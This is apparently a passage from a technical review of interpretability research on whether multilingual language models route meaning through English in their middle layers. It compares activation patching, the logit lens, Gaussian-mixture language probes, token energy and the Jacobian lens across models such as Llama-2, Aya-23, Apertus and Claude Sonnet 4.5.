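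In Gemma-3 4B, which has 34 layers, patches from runs that translate into English had almost no effect before layer 15. Patching at layer 15 raised the output's overlap with the correct English translation by 8.0 points on a 100-point scale, and patching at layer 16 raised it by 28.5 points. Patching in a state from the wrong sentence gave nearly the same gains, 7.8 and 28.5 points. So at layer 16 the patch pushes the output towards English but supplies no usable content.

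Content follows one layer later. On multiple-choice questions about a passage, patching in the state for the same question raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while a state from another question stayed near the 25% that guessing would give. The other two models show the same order at different depths:

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific non-English language |
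|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The steps are less distinct in Llama-3.1, where the switch to English builds up over several layers.

Qian and Scherrer also applied the logit lens to the prompts from the patching experiments. When Gemma translates from English into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the total probability of English function words such as "the" rises from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then falls to 0.03 by layer 33. In translation into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic characters stays at or below 0.10 through layer 23, then jumps to 0.38 at layer 24 and reaches 0.97 at layer 33. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the middle layers predict English, or another well-represented language in the Latin alphabet, before the model switches to the requested language.

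The patches that produced English came from prompts that asked for English, so the state at layer 16 could hold an instruction rather than a default. The argument for a default depends on the contrast with other languages. Patches from prompts that asked for Swedish turned at most 12% of Nynorsk outputs into Swedish, and only from about layer 24. But after the patch, the model may retrieve the requested language again from another position, and Qian and Scherrer acknowledge that their failed patches don't show that a signal is absent. The lens figures above also come from prompts whose source text is English, so some of the English could come from the sentence the model is translating. Wendler and colleagues' prompts from French, German and Russian into Chinese don't have that problem.

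In Llama-2, patching at layer 12 already makes the model answer in Italian, several layers before the lens decodes English words. The English stage therefore can't mean that the output language is still undetermined. It could still mean that the output language affects the computation only in the last layers, and that English words have an advantage until then.

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) patched average outputs of individual attention heads in Aya Expanse and a Llama model. The patches had unusually little effect when English was the language being added or replaced. The paper raises the possibility that English serves as a relatively neutral carrier of meaning. That fits the idea that concepts lean toward English better than the idea that English is a default a patch can easily switch on, though patching single heads may simply work differently from patching whole states.

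A default to English can explain why the lens returns "flower" rather than 花, but not why it returns "flower" rather than "stone". For that, the state must also contain information about flowers that U can decode. The default explanation therefore weakens the case that the concept itself is biased toward English, but not the case that concepts and token vectors overlap to some degree.

Qian and Scherrer's experiments suggest a way to separate the two readings. Adding the average difference between their good and bad runs switched the output to English, so a single direction can cause the switch. One could subtract an English direction from middle-layer states and apply the logit lens again. If "flower" and 花 were then about equally probable, the English readout would mostly reflect a default toward English, but if "flower" were still more probable, the concept itself would lean toward English.

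### When hidden states become organized by the next token

If the middle layers hold a concept and the last layers turn it into a word, the geometry of the hidden states should change between them. In *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) looked for this change in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their main task was calendar arithmetic, such as finding the month that comes four months after March.

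They steered the models at either the "March" token or the last token. Changing the state at "March" towards another month altered the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. At the last token, they changed the state from the average for prompts with one answer to the average for prompts with another. This altered the answer mainly in the last third. The switch between the two ranges of layers was sharp, and it also appeared with days of the week and hours of the clock.

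Haim and McNamee then compared hidden states from 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In the early layers, the angle between two states was unrelated to how similar the models' next-token predictions were. In the last phase, states separated by small angles tended to produce similar predictions. Changing only the direction of the last token's state in that phase could change the answer, while changing only its length had no effect at any depth.

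This gives only limited support to the idea that middle-layer states don't yet follow the geometry of output tokens, because the late onset holds for passages whose compared tokens differ. When the compared token was always a period, the link between angles and predictions grew gradually with depth. Wendler and colleagues' translation prompts all end in the same quotation mark, so the gradual pattern is probably the better guide to them. An angle between whole states also has the same weakness as token energy, because a small component can determine the word while barely affecting the angle. All the tests were also in English.

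*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets a similar late transition differently. It reports that a readout adapted to intermediate states recovers the model's final token early, while the logit lens misses it until the last phase. On this account, the information is present throughout but misaligned with U. However, a score based on the final token would count "flower" as a miss when the answer is 花, so a low score for the logit lens doesn't necessarily mean that it can't read the state.

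### What a whole-state patch leaves open

Patching provides much better evidence than the logit lens that models use concepts they can combine with different languages. It can change the concept or the language without changing the other, and it still works with activations averaged over several languages. For simple nouns in translation prompts, these results would be hard to explain if the model had only separate words for each language.

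These results don't require the concept to lie off the token vectors. Dumas and colleagues copied whole states, so their patches can't show whether the later layers used the parts that U reads strongly or the parts it barely reads. Feucht and colleagues copied only the outputs of selected attention heads, but a head can write to both kinds of directions. Even a perfect separation of concept from language would only show how the two lie relative to each other, not how either lies relative to the token vectors.

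The missing experiment would repeat the "book" and "lemon" swap one band of U's singular directions at a time. Kuleshova and colleagues' dark-space swaps restrict the patch in this way but test English questions, and Gurnee and colleagues' swaps along Jacobian-lens directions choose the directions by word instead of by band. If exchanging only the part of the averaged state that U reads strongly turned the Chinese word for "lemon" into the one for "book", the concept would be largely aligned with U. If only exchanging the weakly read part did this, it would support taking low token energy as a sign that the concept lies largely in directions U reads weakly. The bands would need equal numbers of dimensions, with random subspaces of the same size as controls, because a large enough part of almost any state may carry the concept.

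## Different probes applied to the same hidden states, in Llama-2 and in more multilingual models

Calling a hidden state "English" requires a rule for assigning languages to vectors, and the logit lens is only one such rule. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared several rules on the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The results often differed between rules. Reading the states through U produced more English than clustering them, which doesn't use U.

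### Sorting hidden states by language

The clustering probe comes from Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*. Instead of decoding a state through U, they looked at which language's hidden states it resembles. Their probe handles one layer at a time:

1. Run the model on sentences in each language and save the hidden states.
2. Keep only the principal components that together hold 98% of the variance.
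3. For each language L, compute the mean μ and the covariance Σ of its states. These define a bell-shaped cloud, or Gaussian distribution.
4. For a new state h, compute how dense each cloud is at h, and divide by the sum over all languages.

With N for the density of a cloud, the probability of language L is

P(L | h) = N(h; μ_L, Σ_L) ÷ [N(h; μ₁, Σ₁) + N(h; μ₂, Σ₂) + …]

A set of such clouds is a Gaussian mixture model. Each cloud here belongs to a known language, so the clusters don't have to be inferred from the data, as they often do in mixture models, and the probe is a classifier for the language of the text. Bayazit and colleagues fitted theirs to at most 100 sentences per language and ignored correlations between vector components within a language.

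Ordinary text has no single correct next word whose translations one could look up, so Bayazit and colleagues used an intermediate layer's readout to generate short continuations. They then identified the language of each continuation with a program called GlotLID.

The comparison of the probes used three main measures. Suppose that, for a Turkish prompt, the mixture model returns 70% Turkish, 20% English and 10% French, while the logit lens returns 60% English, 30% Turkish and 10% French. Dominance is the highest probability in a distribution, so it is 0.7 for the mixture model and 0.6 for the lens. The pivot rate is the share of prompts whose leading language differs from the language of the task, so this prompt counts as a pivot only for the lens. A prompt can count as a pivot even if the model doesn't translate anything. Agreement is the share of prompts for which both probes have the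 same leading language, and here they differ.

### One state, two languages

In the toy model with three tokens, the logit lens decodes the state (5, 2, 14) as "flower" with a probability of 97%. Suppose that states from Chinese text have the mean (4, 3, 12), states from English text have the mean (6, 1, 8), and both have a variance of 4 along each axis. The squared distance from (5, 2, 14) is 6 to the Chinese mean and 38 to the English one. The density of Chinese states at that point is therefore e^((38 − 6)/8), or about 55, times that of English states, and the mixture model gives a 98% probability that the state came from Chinese text.

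Both probes' results are correct. The state is equally far from both means along the first two axes, so the mixture model's classification depends entirely on the third axis, which U maps to zero. A model that has to predict a word while also representing the input language could easily produce such states.

Like the lens, the mixture model can turn small differences into near certainty. If the means of two languages differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation along each of 1,000 independent components, the model gives a state at one language's mean odds of about 150 to 1 in favor of that language. Dominance can therefore be high even when language identity takes up little of the state.

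### Llama-2, Aya-23 and Apertus

Developers often don't publish their training mix, so Bayazit and colleagues ranked models by accuracy on INCLUDE, a set of questions that test regional knowledge in many languages. They looked most closely at Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model.

The readout through U used 16,146 prompts for translation between nine non-English languages and counted every token that could begin the right word in each candidate language. The mixture model was applied to INCLUDE questions in ten non-English languages.

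| Model | INCLUDE accuracy | Translation prompts, read through U | INCLUDE prompts, mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | English often keeps a relatively high probability | Pivots to English and to other languages |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | Weaker English | Pronounced but temporary rise in English pivots |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | Weakest English, and the target language rises earlier | Pivots almost entirely to languages other than English |

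The readout through U becomes less English as the INCLUDE score rises. The mixture model's results don't follow this order, since Aya-23 has a clear English phase despite being more multilingual than Llama-2. The English pivots in these two models are some of the best evidence that the English lean isn't purely an artifact of U, because the mixture model never uses U and the prompts contain no English questions. The pivots may not involve much meaning, though, since the tokens that most clearly fell into another language's cloud in Shani and Basirat's experiment were mainly function words, cognates and shared vocabulary.

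Llama-2's score on INCLUDE is also close to the 26.2% of GPT-2, a much weaker model. Llama-2's hidden states on these questions may therefore be weak evidence of how it handles foreign-language tasks that it can do.

On the same INCLUDE prompts, the mixture model generally gave more probability to the prompt's language and less to English than the raw logit lens did. The gap was widest in the third quarter of the layers, and in models with moderate multilingual ability such as Llama-3.1. The probes also gave different results for where languages mix. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, dominance as measured by the mixture model dropped sharply near the start and recovered through the middle and late layers. In Apertus, it stayed low until it rose late in the network. The decoding probes' results generally changed much later in the network.

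Bayazit and colleagues then followed Apertus and OLMo-2, a model trained mainly on English, through ten training checkpoints from 210 billion to about 4 trillion tokens. The mixture model and the decoding probe agreed little at any stage, and least in Apertus. Uncertainty doesn't explain the disagreement, since the dominance of both probes reached about 0.9 in the late layers of Apertus after the first 20–40% of training. When two confident probes disagree about an ordinary sentence, at least one of them indicates a language other than that of the text.

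The subject of the questions barely affected the pattern. Bayazit and colleagues had expected instruction tuning to push the models towards English, but the instruction-tuned versions differed only modestly from the base versions.

### Three probes with three leanings

Each probe is biased by design toward certain languages. The logit lens favors languages whose tokens are easy to reach through U. The tuned lens is trained to match the final prediction, so it favors the output language, and in this study it moved probability from English to the language of the task. The mixture model is fitted to states from text in known languages, so it favors the language of the input. INCLUDE questions are never in English, and a model normally continues in the language of the question, so the tuned lens and the mixture model are both biased toward returning less English than the logit lens.

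The comparison still shows that how English a state appears depends partly on the readout. Some of the English that the logit lens returns must come from the unembedding matrix U, and in open text some may come from the vocabulary. If most tokens that clearly belong to one language are English, even a random vector will usually decode to English. Decoding random vectors the same way would measure this effect. The translation test should be less affected, because it counts only tokens that could begin a correct word, and the lens did return much less English there than in open text.

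The mixture model is no better at measuring how well hidden states align with U, because replacing U with any other matrix would not change its results. The probe can therefore assign English a low probability even if concepts lie exactly along English token vectors, as long as some other part of the state identifies the text as Turkish.

Shani and Basirat's own results are also a reason not to treat the nearest cloud as the language a model works in. They tested mGPT and BLOOM, two multilingual models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, on nine languages. In the middle layers of one of them, the English cloud attracted at most 4.8% of the tokens from any other language, while the Hindi cloud attracted between 15% and 35%. If the nearest cloud identified a pivot language, this model's pivot would be Hindi. Shani and Basirat suspect an effect of punctuation in Hindi's script or of the training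 data, and conclude that the signs of any dominant language are weak. Neither model was trained on nearly as much English as Llama-2, so the lack of an English effect in them is only weak evidence about Llama-2.

Nobody can check which probe is right, because there is no independent record of the language that a middle-layer state is "in". Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they did no causal experiments. A useful next step would be to apply the mixture model to translation prompts. In a French-to-Chinese prompt, the input language, the output language and English are all different, so the probe's lean towards the input language could be distinguished from a lean towards the output language.

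### What changes when the training data changes

Comparing Llama-2 with Apertus doesn't isolate the effect of training data, because the two models differ in many other ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, came closer by including models that started as Llama-2 and then received more training in another language. They applied the logit lens while the models filled in a missing word in a Japanese sentence:

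| Model | Training text | Languages decoded in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, about 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2, then 90% Japanese and 10% English | Japanese and English |
| LLM-jp-3 | From scratch, 48.6% Japanese and 45.8% English | Mostly Japanese |

LLM-jp-3 was trained on almost as much English as Japanese, yet its middle-layer readout on Japanese prompts contains very little English. So the language decoded from the middle layers depends on the language of the task as well as on which language is largest in the training data, at least when the model handles more than one language well.

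The lens output also differs between the three models when they translate French "préparation" into Chinese 准备. In Llama-2 the lens returns "prepar", the beginning of an English word. In LLM-jp-3 it returns Japanese 準備, although Japanese is neither the source nor the target language, and in Swallow it returns both. Apparently a language that the model handles well and that resembles the target can take the place of English, which makes it hard to argue that English words have a special role in how transformers represent meaning.

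Earlier layers generally favored whichever familiar language was closer to the source, and later layers favored the one closer to the target. The pattern was less clear for French-specialized models, partly because some of the English answers are also French words.

Even comparing the logit lens readouts of Llama-2 and Swallow doesn't show whether changes in the hidden states or in U made Swallow's readout more Japanese, since further training can change both. Applying Llama-2's U to Swallow's hidden states, for tokens in both vocabularies, might help separate the two effects.

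Zhong and colleagues also looked for a bias in content. They asked the models in Japanese for the official language of "our country". Llama-2 answered 英語 (English), while Swallow and LLM-jp-3 answered 日本語 (Japanese). Llama-2 answered in the right language, but its answer reflected an English-speaking country. This is closer to what Wendler and colleagues meant by a semantic bias than the word "flower" is. The evidence is limited because there were only 49 questions, and because a model could favor American facts without its hidden states lying near English tokens.

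Results on Aya-23 are more mixed. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to 54 translation tasks in 13 languages. When Aya-23-8B translates from English into Chinese, layers 20–27 give noticeable probability to several languages, including Japanese, while Llama 3.1 8B shows mostly English until the last layers. Across all tasks, the two models differed significantly for eight of the 13 languages. The paper names seven of these, including Chinese, Japanese and German but not English. It also reports that English remained significantly more active than other languages in Aya-23. More balanced training seems to add other languages to the readout more clearly than it removes English.

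These curves aren't directly comparable with those for Llama-2, because Trinley and colleagues skipped the final normalization and ignored probabilities below 0.1. But Schut and colleagues counted fewer words passing through English in Aya-23 than in Gemma 2, which also suggests that the lean towards English is weaker, though still present, in Aya-23.

Newer reasoning models also vary. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first token of the reasoning and found that Qwen-3 shifts to English at an earlier layer than Swallow and CAT-Thinking, two models adapted to Japanese. But in the last layers, Swallow shifts to English and CAT-Thinking to other languages, so adapting a model to Japanese doesn't by itself determine which language its last layers decode to.

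### Geometric evidence for a center near English

Some studies that compare hidden states directly do find results that favor English. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) gave Llama 3 8B 1,000 questions in each of five languages and plotted the hidden state of each question's last token in two dimensions. The languages formed separate groups in the early layers, moved closer together in the middle and separated again at the end. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean didn't fully join the others even in the middle layers.

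Tezuka and Inoue then looked for neurons that move states into this shared region. Normally, an English sentence and its translation have more similar hidden states than two sentences with different meanings. Switching off 1,000 of these neurons (0.2% of the total) sharply reduced this gap in similarity, while switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model actively brings translations closer together.

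This result is much weaker evidence that the languages meet in English, because Tezuka and Inoue assumed that they do. They averaged Japanese and English states to find the center of the region the two languages share, so that center was halfway to English by definition. Three of the five languages are also European and use the Latin alphabet, so a neutral meeting point for this group could easily look close to English. A fairer test would repeat the search with Japanese and Korean as the pair and check whether both still move towards English.

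*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that predictions develop in much the same way across languages inside reasoning models, and that this development broadly matches English. Liu, Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of an English-centered pathway. But if all languages follow nearly the same path, each will match English, and most will match one another about as well. English would stand out if the other languages matched it more closely than they matched one another.

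*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) suggests that the shared space is more language-neutral. It breaks the models' computations into learned features and finds that the representations of different languages converge in the middle layers, regardless of how much English the training mix contained. Convergence therefore doesn't seem to require a dominant language, though one could still bias the shared representations towards itself.

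### Language information in every layer

Hidden states can converge across languages in the middle layers and still carry information about which language the input is in. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. They averaged the hidden states within each sentence and trained a linear classifier to recognize about 200 languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below 0.88.

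Another test used 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of the sentences were closest to the average state of their own language. The clusters overlapped somewhat more in the middle, but the states were still clearly grouped largely by language. Basirat (2025), in *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, likewise found that decoder-only models, the type that includes Llama, gradually develop distinct spaces for individual languages.

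These findings rule out a strict version of the concept space, in which middle-layer states contain no trace of the input language, but as Martins and Dunn acknowledge, the states could still have a shared concept component. If a state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, a classifier can detect the language from the language part while later layers use the concept part. Averaging over a sentence also makes language easier to detect, because the words change from token to token but the language stays the same. The results fit Wendler and colleagues' view that middle-layer states contain information about language and context as well as the concept.

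The study also shows how a nearest-average probe can go wrong. Martins and Dunn collected 70 sentences that are valid in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). In the last layer, 68% were closest to the French average, although none could be French. This rose to 97% when an unmistakably Portuguese sentence came first. The averages came from parliamentary debates and the test sentences from news sources, so a difference in style or length may have outweighed the language. Mixture models can also confuse language with such factors.

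A small change in a hidden state may be enough to switch the language of the output. In *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues hypothesize that a few coordinates govern the switch from English-like states to the target language, and that these coordinates are the same from the intermediate layers to the last. If they are right, the logit lens output could change from "flower" to 花 while the rest of the state, and perhaps the cluster it falls in, hardly changed.

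### Token energy in newer models

Wendler and colleagues' extension to Mistral-7B appears to be the only measurement of token energy outside the Llama-2 family. The studies of Aya-23, Apertus and the Japanese models track which language a probe returns, but they don't measure how closely the whole hidden state points towards the token vectors. So it is unknown whether low token energy occurs only with a strong English readout or also in models where that readout is weak.

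Apertus and OLMo-2 would be good models to test because their developers have released checkpoints from throughout training. Measuring energy and the English readout at the same checkpoints would show whether they change together. If middle-layer energy in Apertus were as far below the energy of a random direction as it is in Llama-2, low energy would probably have little to do with English in particular. If it were much closer to the energy of a random direction, the low energy in Llama-2 might partly reflect its mostly English training data. The comparison would need centered token vectors and a separate random baseline for each model.

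## Carrying word directions back to the middle layers: the Jacobian lens

A middle layer could tie each concept to a word without using that word's token vector. Its directions might be rotated relative to the unembedding matrix U until later layers align them. Testing this requires knowing which middle-layer direction belongs to which word. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates these directions from what the later layers do. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

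### From a small push to a direction for every word

Suppose one adds a small vector δ to the hidden state h at some layer and token position, then lets the rest of the model run. The final hidden state changes as well, both at that position and at later ones, because attention heads copy information forward. If the push is small enough, the change is proportional to it:

change in final state ≈ (∂h_final / ∂h) δ

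The term in brackets is the Jacobian, a square table of derivatives. The entry in row i and column k gives the change in entry i of the final state per unit change in entry k of h.

The Jacobian of a single prompt mixes a push's general effect with effects specific to that prompt. When a prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a push towards "spider" makes "8" more probable. In most other texts, the same push would mainly make the model more likely to mention spiders. To isolate the general effect, Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, over every position where the push is applied, and over every position from there on where it could have an effect. This produces one matrix, J, for each layer.

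Multiplying by U converts a change in the final state into a change in the logits. If the divisor in the final normalization stays constant, the logit of a token with token vector u changes on average by

u · (Jδ) = (Jᵀu) · δ

The vector v = Jᵀu is the token's J-lens vector. It is a row of the matrix UJ, just as u is a row of U, and of all pushes with the same length, the one along v raises the token's logit the most. To decode a whole state, the J-lens substitutes J for the remaining layers and then applies the model's usual last steps:

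J-lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, then v equals u and the formula becomes the logit lens. Each layer adds to a running sum, so the Jacobian from a position to itself is the identity plus the derivative of everything the later layers add. The logit lens omits this derivative.

### A state at right angles to its word

A two-dimensional model shows how much this can matter. Its token vectors are (10, 0) for "flower" and (−10, 0) for "stone", and its middle-layer state is (0, 1). The state is at right angles to both token vectors, so its token energy is zero and the logit lens gives each word a probability of 50%.

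Now suppose the later layers rotate every vector a quarter turn clockwise, which sends (x, y) to (y, −x). They turn the state (0, 1) into the final state (1, 0) by adding (1, −1). The J-lens vectors are then (0, 10) for "flower" and (0, −10) for "stone". The original state (0, 1) has a cosine of 1 with the "flower" vector, and the J-lens gives "flower" a probability of almost 100%. A state can therefore have zero token energy even when it points exactly in the direction of one word's J-lens vector.

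The vertical axis in the example could equally represent a language-neutral concept of flowers, which the later layers convert into the word. The J-lens would still return "flower", because pushing the state towards the concept makes the model output the word.

Angles between word vectors could help distinguish a rotated dictionary from shared concepts. A rotation preserves angles, so in a rotated dictionary the angle between the J-lens vectors of "flower" and 花 would be the same as the angle between their token vectors. If both words depended on a shared concept in the middle layers, the angle between their J-lens vectors there should be smaller than the angle between their token vectors.

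For English words, there is some evidence against a pure rotation. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared the angles between 1,456 words across 23 open models. On a scale where 0 means unrelated patterns of angles and 1 means matching ones, models from different families averaged 0.64 for their token vectors and 0.78 for their J-lens vectors in late layers. Pure rotations would have left the two scores equal. The later layers must therefore change the angles between words, and different models seem to do so in similar ways.

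Murphy and Brostow also address the concern that angles inside a model depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. In the models they study, each layer normalizes the hidden state before using it. Once the normalization's learned gain is folded into the weights that follow, the only coordinate changes compatible with normalization are rotations and uniform scaling, which preserve angles. This is a reason to combine the gain with U, as Cancedda did, when measuring cosines with token vectors.

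### Where the two lenses agree

Gurnee and colleagues compared the two lenses in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the model, the J-lens vectors are nearly orthogonal to the token vectors, and neither lens returns anything meaningful. Between 38% and 58% of the model's depth, the average cosine between a token's two vectors rises from near zero to about 0.7. There, the J-lens often recovers intermediate steps that the logit lens misses, and the two rarely agree on the top word. Their readouts converge between 62% and 92%, and in the last few layers the lenses are practically identical.

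A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so at 58% depth only about half of a typical J-lens vector's squared length lies along its token vector. In Llama-2 70B, turning a word's direction by that much would lower its cosine with the token vector from 0.1 to 0.07. The word's probability under the logit lens would fall from 97% to about a third, still far ahead of any other token. The logit lens can therefore return the right English word even when the word's direction has turned considerably.

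The English phase in Llama-2 70B runs from about 51% to 88% of the model's depth, which is mostly the range where the lenses converge in Sonnet 4.5. If the two models are similar in this respect, the J-lens would probably return "flower" there too, though nobody seems to have tried it on those prompts.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lenses on six sets of prompts that require a known but unspoken intermediate word. The J-lens ranked these words higher than the logit lens did on every set. The margin was modest for facts that take two steps to recall and substantial for multilingual prompts.

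J also includes effects on later positions, so undoing a rotation explains only part of this advantage. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, points out that versions of the J-lens limited to the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens in these tests. Most of the gap would then come from words the model might use later. In the "fleur" prompt, only the next token matters, so the J-lens may add less there. However, Gurnee and colleagues find the single-position version more readable than the logit lens in earlier layers.

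### From "big" to 长

One of the paper's multilingual prompts is a request in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and the model outputs 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens returns 大, the English words "big" and "bigger", and the word "Chinese".

The researchers then calculated how much of each English word's J-lens vector the state contained. They swapped the amounts for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", and left the part of the state at right angles to these vectors unchanged. The model now answered 长 ("long").

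This is stronger evidence than a readout, because a shift along English word directions changed a Chinese answer. But it doesn't establish that the model goes through English. The reviewer expects the token vectors of translations to be quite similar. If the same is true of their J-lens vectors, replacing "big" with "long" also partly replaces 大 with 长. The reviewer also suspects that English words may top the list only because their token vectors are longer, which makes their logits vary more.

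The averaging could itself bias the J-lens towards English. Suppose a middle layer holds a concept of bigness that favours neither language, and later layers turn it into "big" in English text and 大 in Chinese text. If 95% of the passages used to compute J are English, J maps the concept to roughly 0.95 times the vector for "big" plus 0.05 times the vector for 大, so the J-lens returns "big". Gurnee and colleagues took their passages from text that resembles pretraining data, which tends to be mostly English. Computing J from Chinese passages alone would show how much the choice of passages affects the result.

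In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage followed by a question, and the researchers swapped the J-lens coordinates of "Spanish" and "French" at the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. This held across eight passages.

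The model therefore seems to have at least two representations of the language. One lies along the direction for the word "Spanish" and determines what the model says about the passage, while the other keeps its writing in Spanish. Similarly, the word "Chinese" in the readout for 小 may not be what makes the model answer in Chinese.

### Six percent of the variance

The J-lens can also show how much of a hidden state consists of words. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all sums of positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. They call the sum closest to a given state its J-space component. In the layers between 38% and 92% of the model's depth, this component explains at most 10% of the variance in hidden states beyond what the same number of random directions explain.

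The researchers then did the same for individual concepts. They prompted the model with "Tell me about" a concept, took the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. A combination of 16 J-lens vectors accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the resulting vector's variance.

The researchers compared the two parts in two tests. In the naming test, the model selects an item from a category, such as sports, and then names it. The researchers swap in a different item, for example replacing soccer with rugby, and the swap succeeds if the new item is among the model's top five answers. In the two-hop test, the model must infer an intermediate that it does not output, such as a country, to reach the answer. The swap succeeds if the answer that fits the new country ranks first. For this test, the researchers built the concept vectors from several prompts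 that imply the same intermediate. Typically, 25 J-lens vectors explained 10–15% of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Success in the naming test | Success in the two-hop test |
|---|---|---|
| The words' own J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

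A small component can have such a large effect because variance measures only its length, while its influence also depends on how strongly later layers respond to it. Each layer contains an MLP, a block that processes every position separately. In the middle layers, these blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions.

Suppose 6.5% of a concept vector's squared length lies in the J-space and the remainder behaves like a random direction. If an MLP block amplifies the J-space component ten times as much as the remainder, the component's squared length grows 100 times as much. The ratio of the two parts in the output is then 650 to 93.5, so the J-space component makes up about 87% of the output's squared length. This estimate is rough because real MLPs are nonlinear, but it shows why a low share of length, which is also what token energy measures, is a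 poor guide to influence.

The naming test favours the J-space component in one respect, because Gurnee and colleagues rescaled all swaps to the same size. The component has 6.5% of the squared length, so it is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, and rescaling made it almost four times as strong relative to the remainder as it normally is. The 59% and 5% therefore measure how effective the two directions are at equal length, not how much each contributes in an ordinary run.

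### How much the definition guarantees

Gurnee and colleagues constructed J-lens vectors to affect the model's output, so it is unsurprising that they do. The poor result for the remainder also follows partly from the method, because fitting the closest combination of J-lens vectors leaves a remainder that is nearly orthogonal to the vectors used. If those include the word's own vector, adding the remainder should hardly change that word's logit, at least for small additions and on average over contexts.

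The two-hop test is more informative because the model never outputs the intermediate word. If swapping China for France changes which capital the model gives, later layers must have used the country to work out the answer, unless the vector for "France" already contains some of "Paris". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answer directly, and found that swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the network. The reviewer repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and considers them replicated, although on some prompts the two kinds of swap worked about equally well.

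Swapping the remainder still succeeded in 28% of the two-hop trials. The remainder could affect the answer directly, or later layers could use it to reconstruct the concept in the J-space. To find out which, the researchers repeated the swap while holding the concept's J-lens coordinates at every position and layer to their values from an unmodified run. The success rate fell to 6%, which suggests that the remainder mostly works through the word directions.

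The same control is much less informative in the naming test. In the last layers, a word's J-lens vector is almost the same as its token vector. Fixing that coordinate there nearly fixes the word's logit too, so the model could hardly name the new item, whatever earlier layers had done. The two-hop test avoids this problem unless the answer is among the 25 fitted words, because the fixed coordinates belong to the intermediate rather than the answer.

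How much of a concept lies outside the J-space depends on how many J-lens vectors one may combine. With the J-lens vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the state (3, 1) is 90% inside the J-space if one may use a single vector, and entirely inside if one may use both. A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has entries, and the J-lens vectors typically span the whole space, so the 93% figure doesn't mean that 93% of a concept lies at right angles to all words. "Outside" means only that no combination of a few J-lens vectors adds up to the vector, which is different from lying in the dark space, which barely affects U's output.

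The choice of vocabulary also matters. The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has no single direction for "blackmail", which Claude's tokenizer splits into multiple tokens. Gurnee and colleagues trained another model to describe Claude Haiku 4.5's states with short phrases instead. Combinations of these phrases explained 31% of the variance, after a rescaling that evens out the directions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 10%, but it suggests that some of what the J-lens leaves out can still be put into words.

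Some content seems to have no active word direction. The researchers built a detector for past tense and removed its J-space component. Past-tense sentences raised the detector's score by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. In a related test, the model continued a past-tense passage in the correct tense, and "past" never appeared in the readout.

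One would expect this if the model used an abstract representation that lies off its word directions. But tense is very different from a concept like a flower. Gurnee and colleagues also looked at directions from sparse autoencoders, and those unrelated to any small set of words were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. The two-hop results suggest that the model relies mostly on word directions when it reasons with something nameable, such as a country.

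### GPT-2 and 19 other open models

An independent attempt to replicate the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens did not beat the logit lens at any of the 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, and beat it at only one of 23 in GPT-2 medium, by a single place. A coding error probably doesn't explain this, because the program exactly reproduced the logit lens when J was the identity, and its derivatives matched direct measurements.

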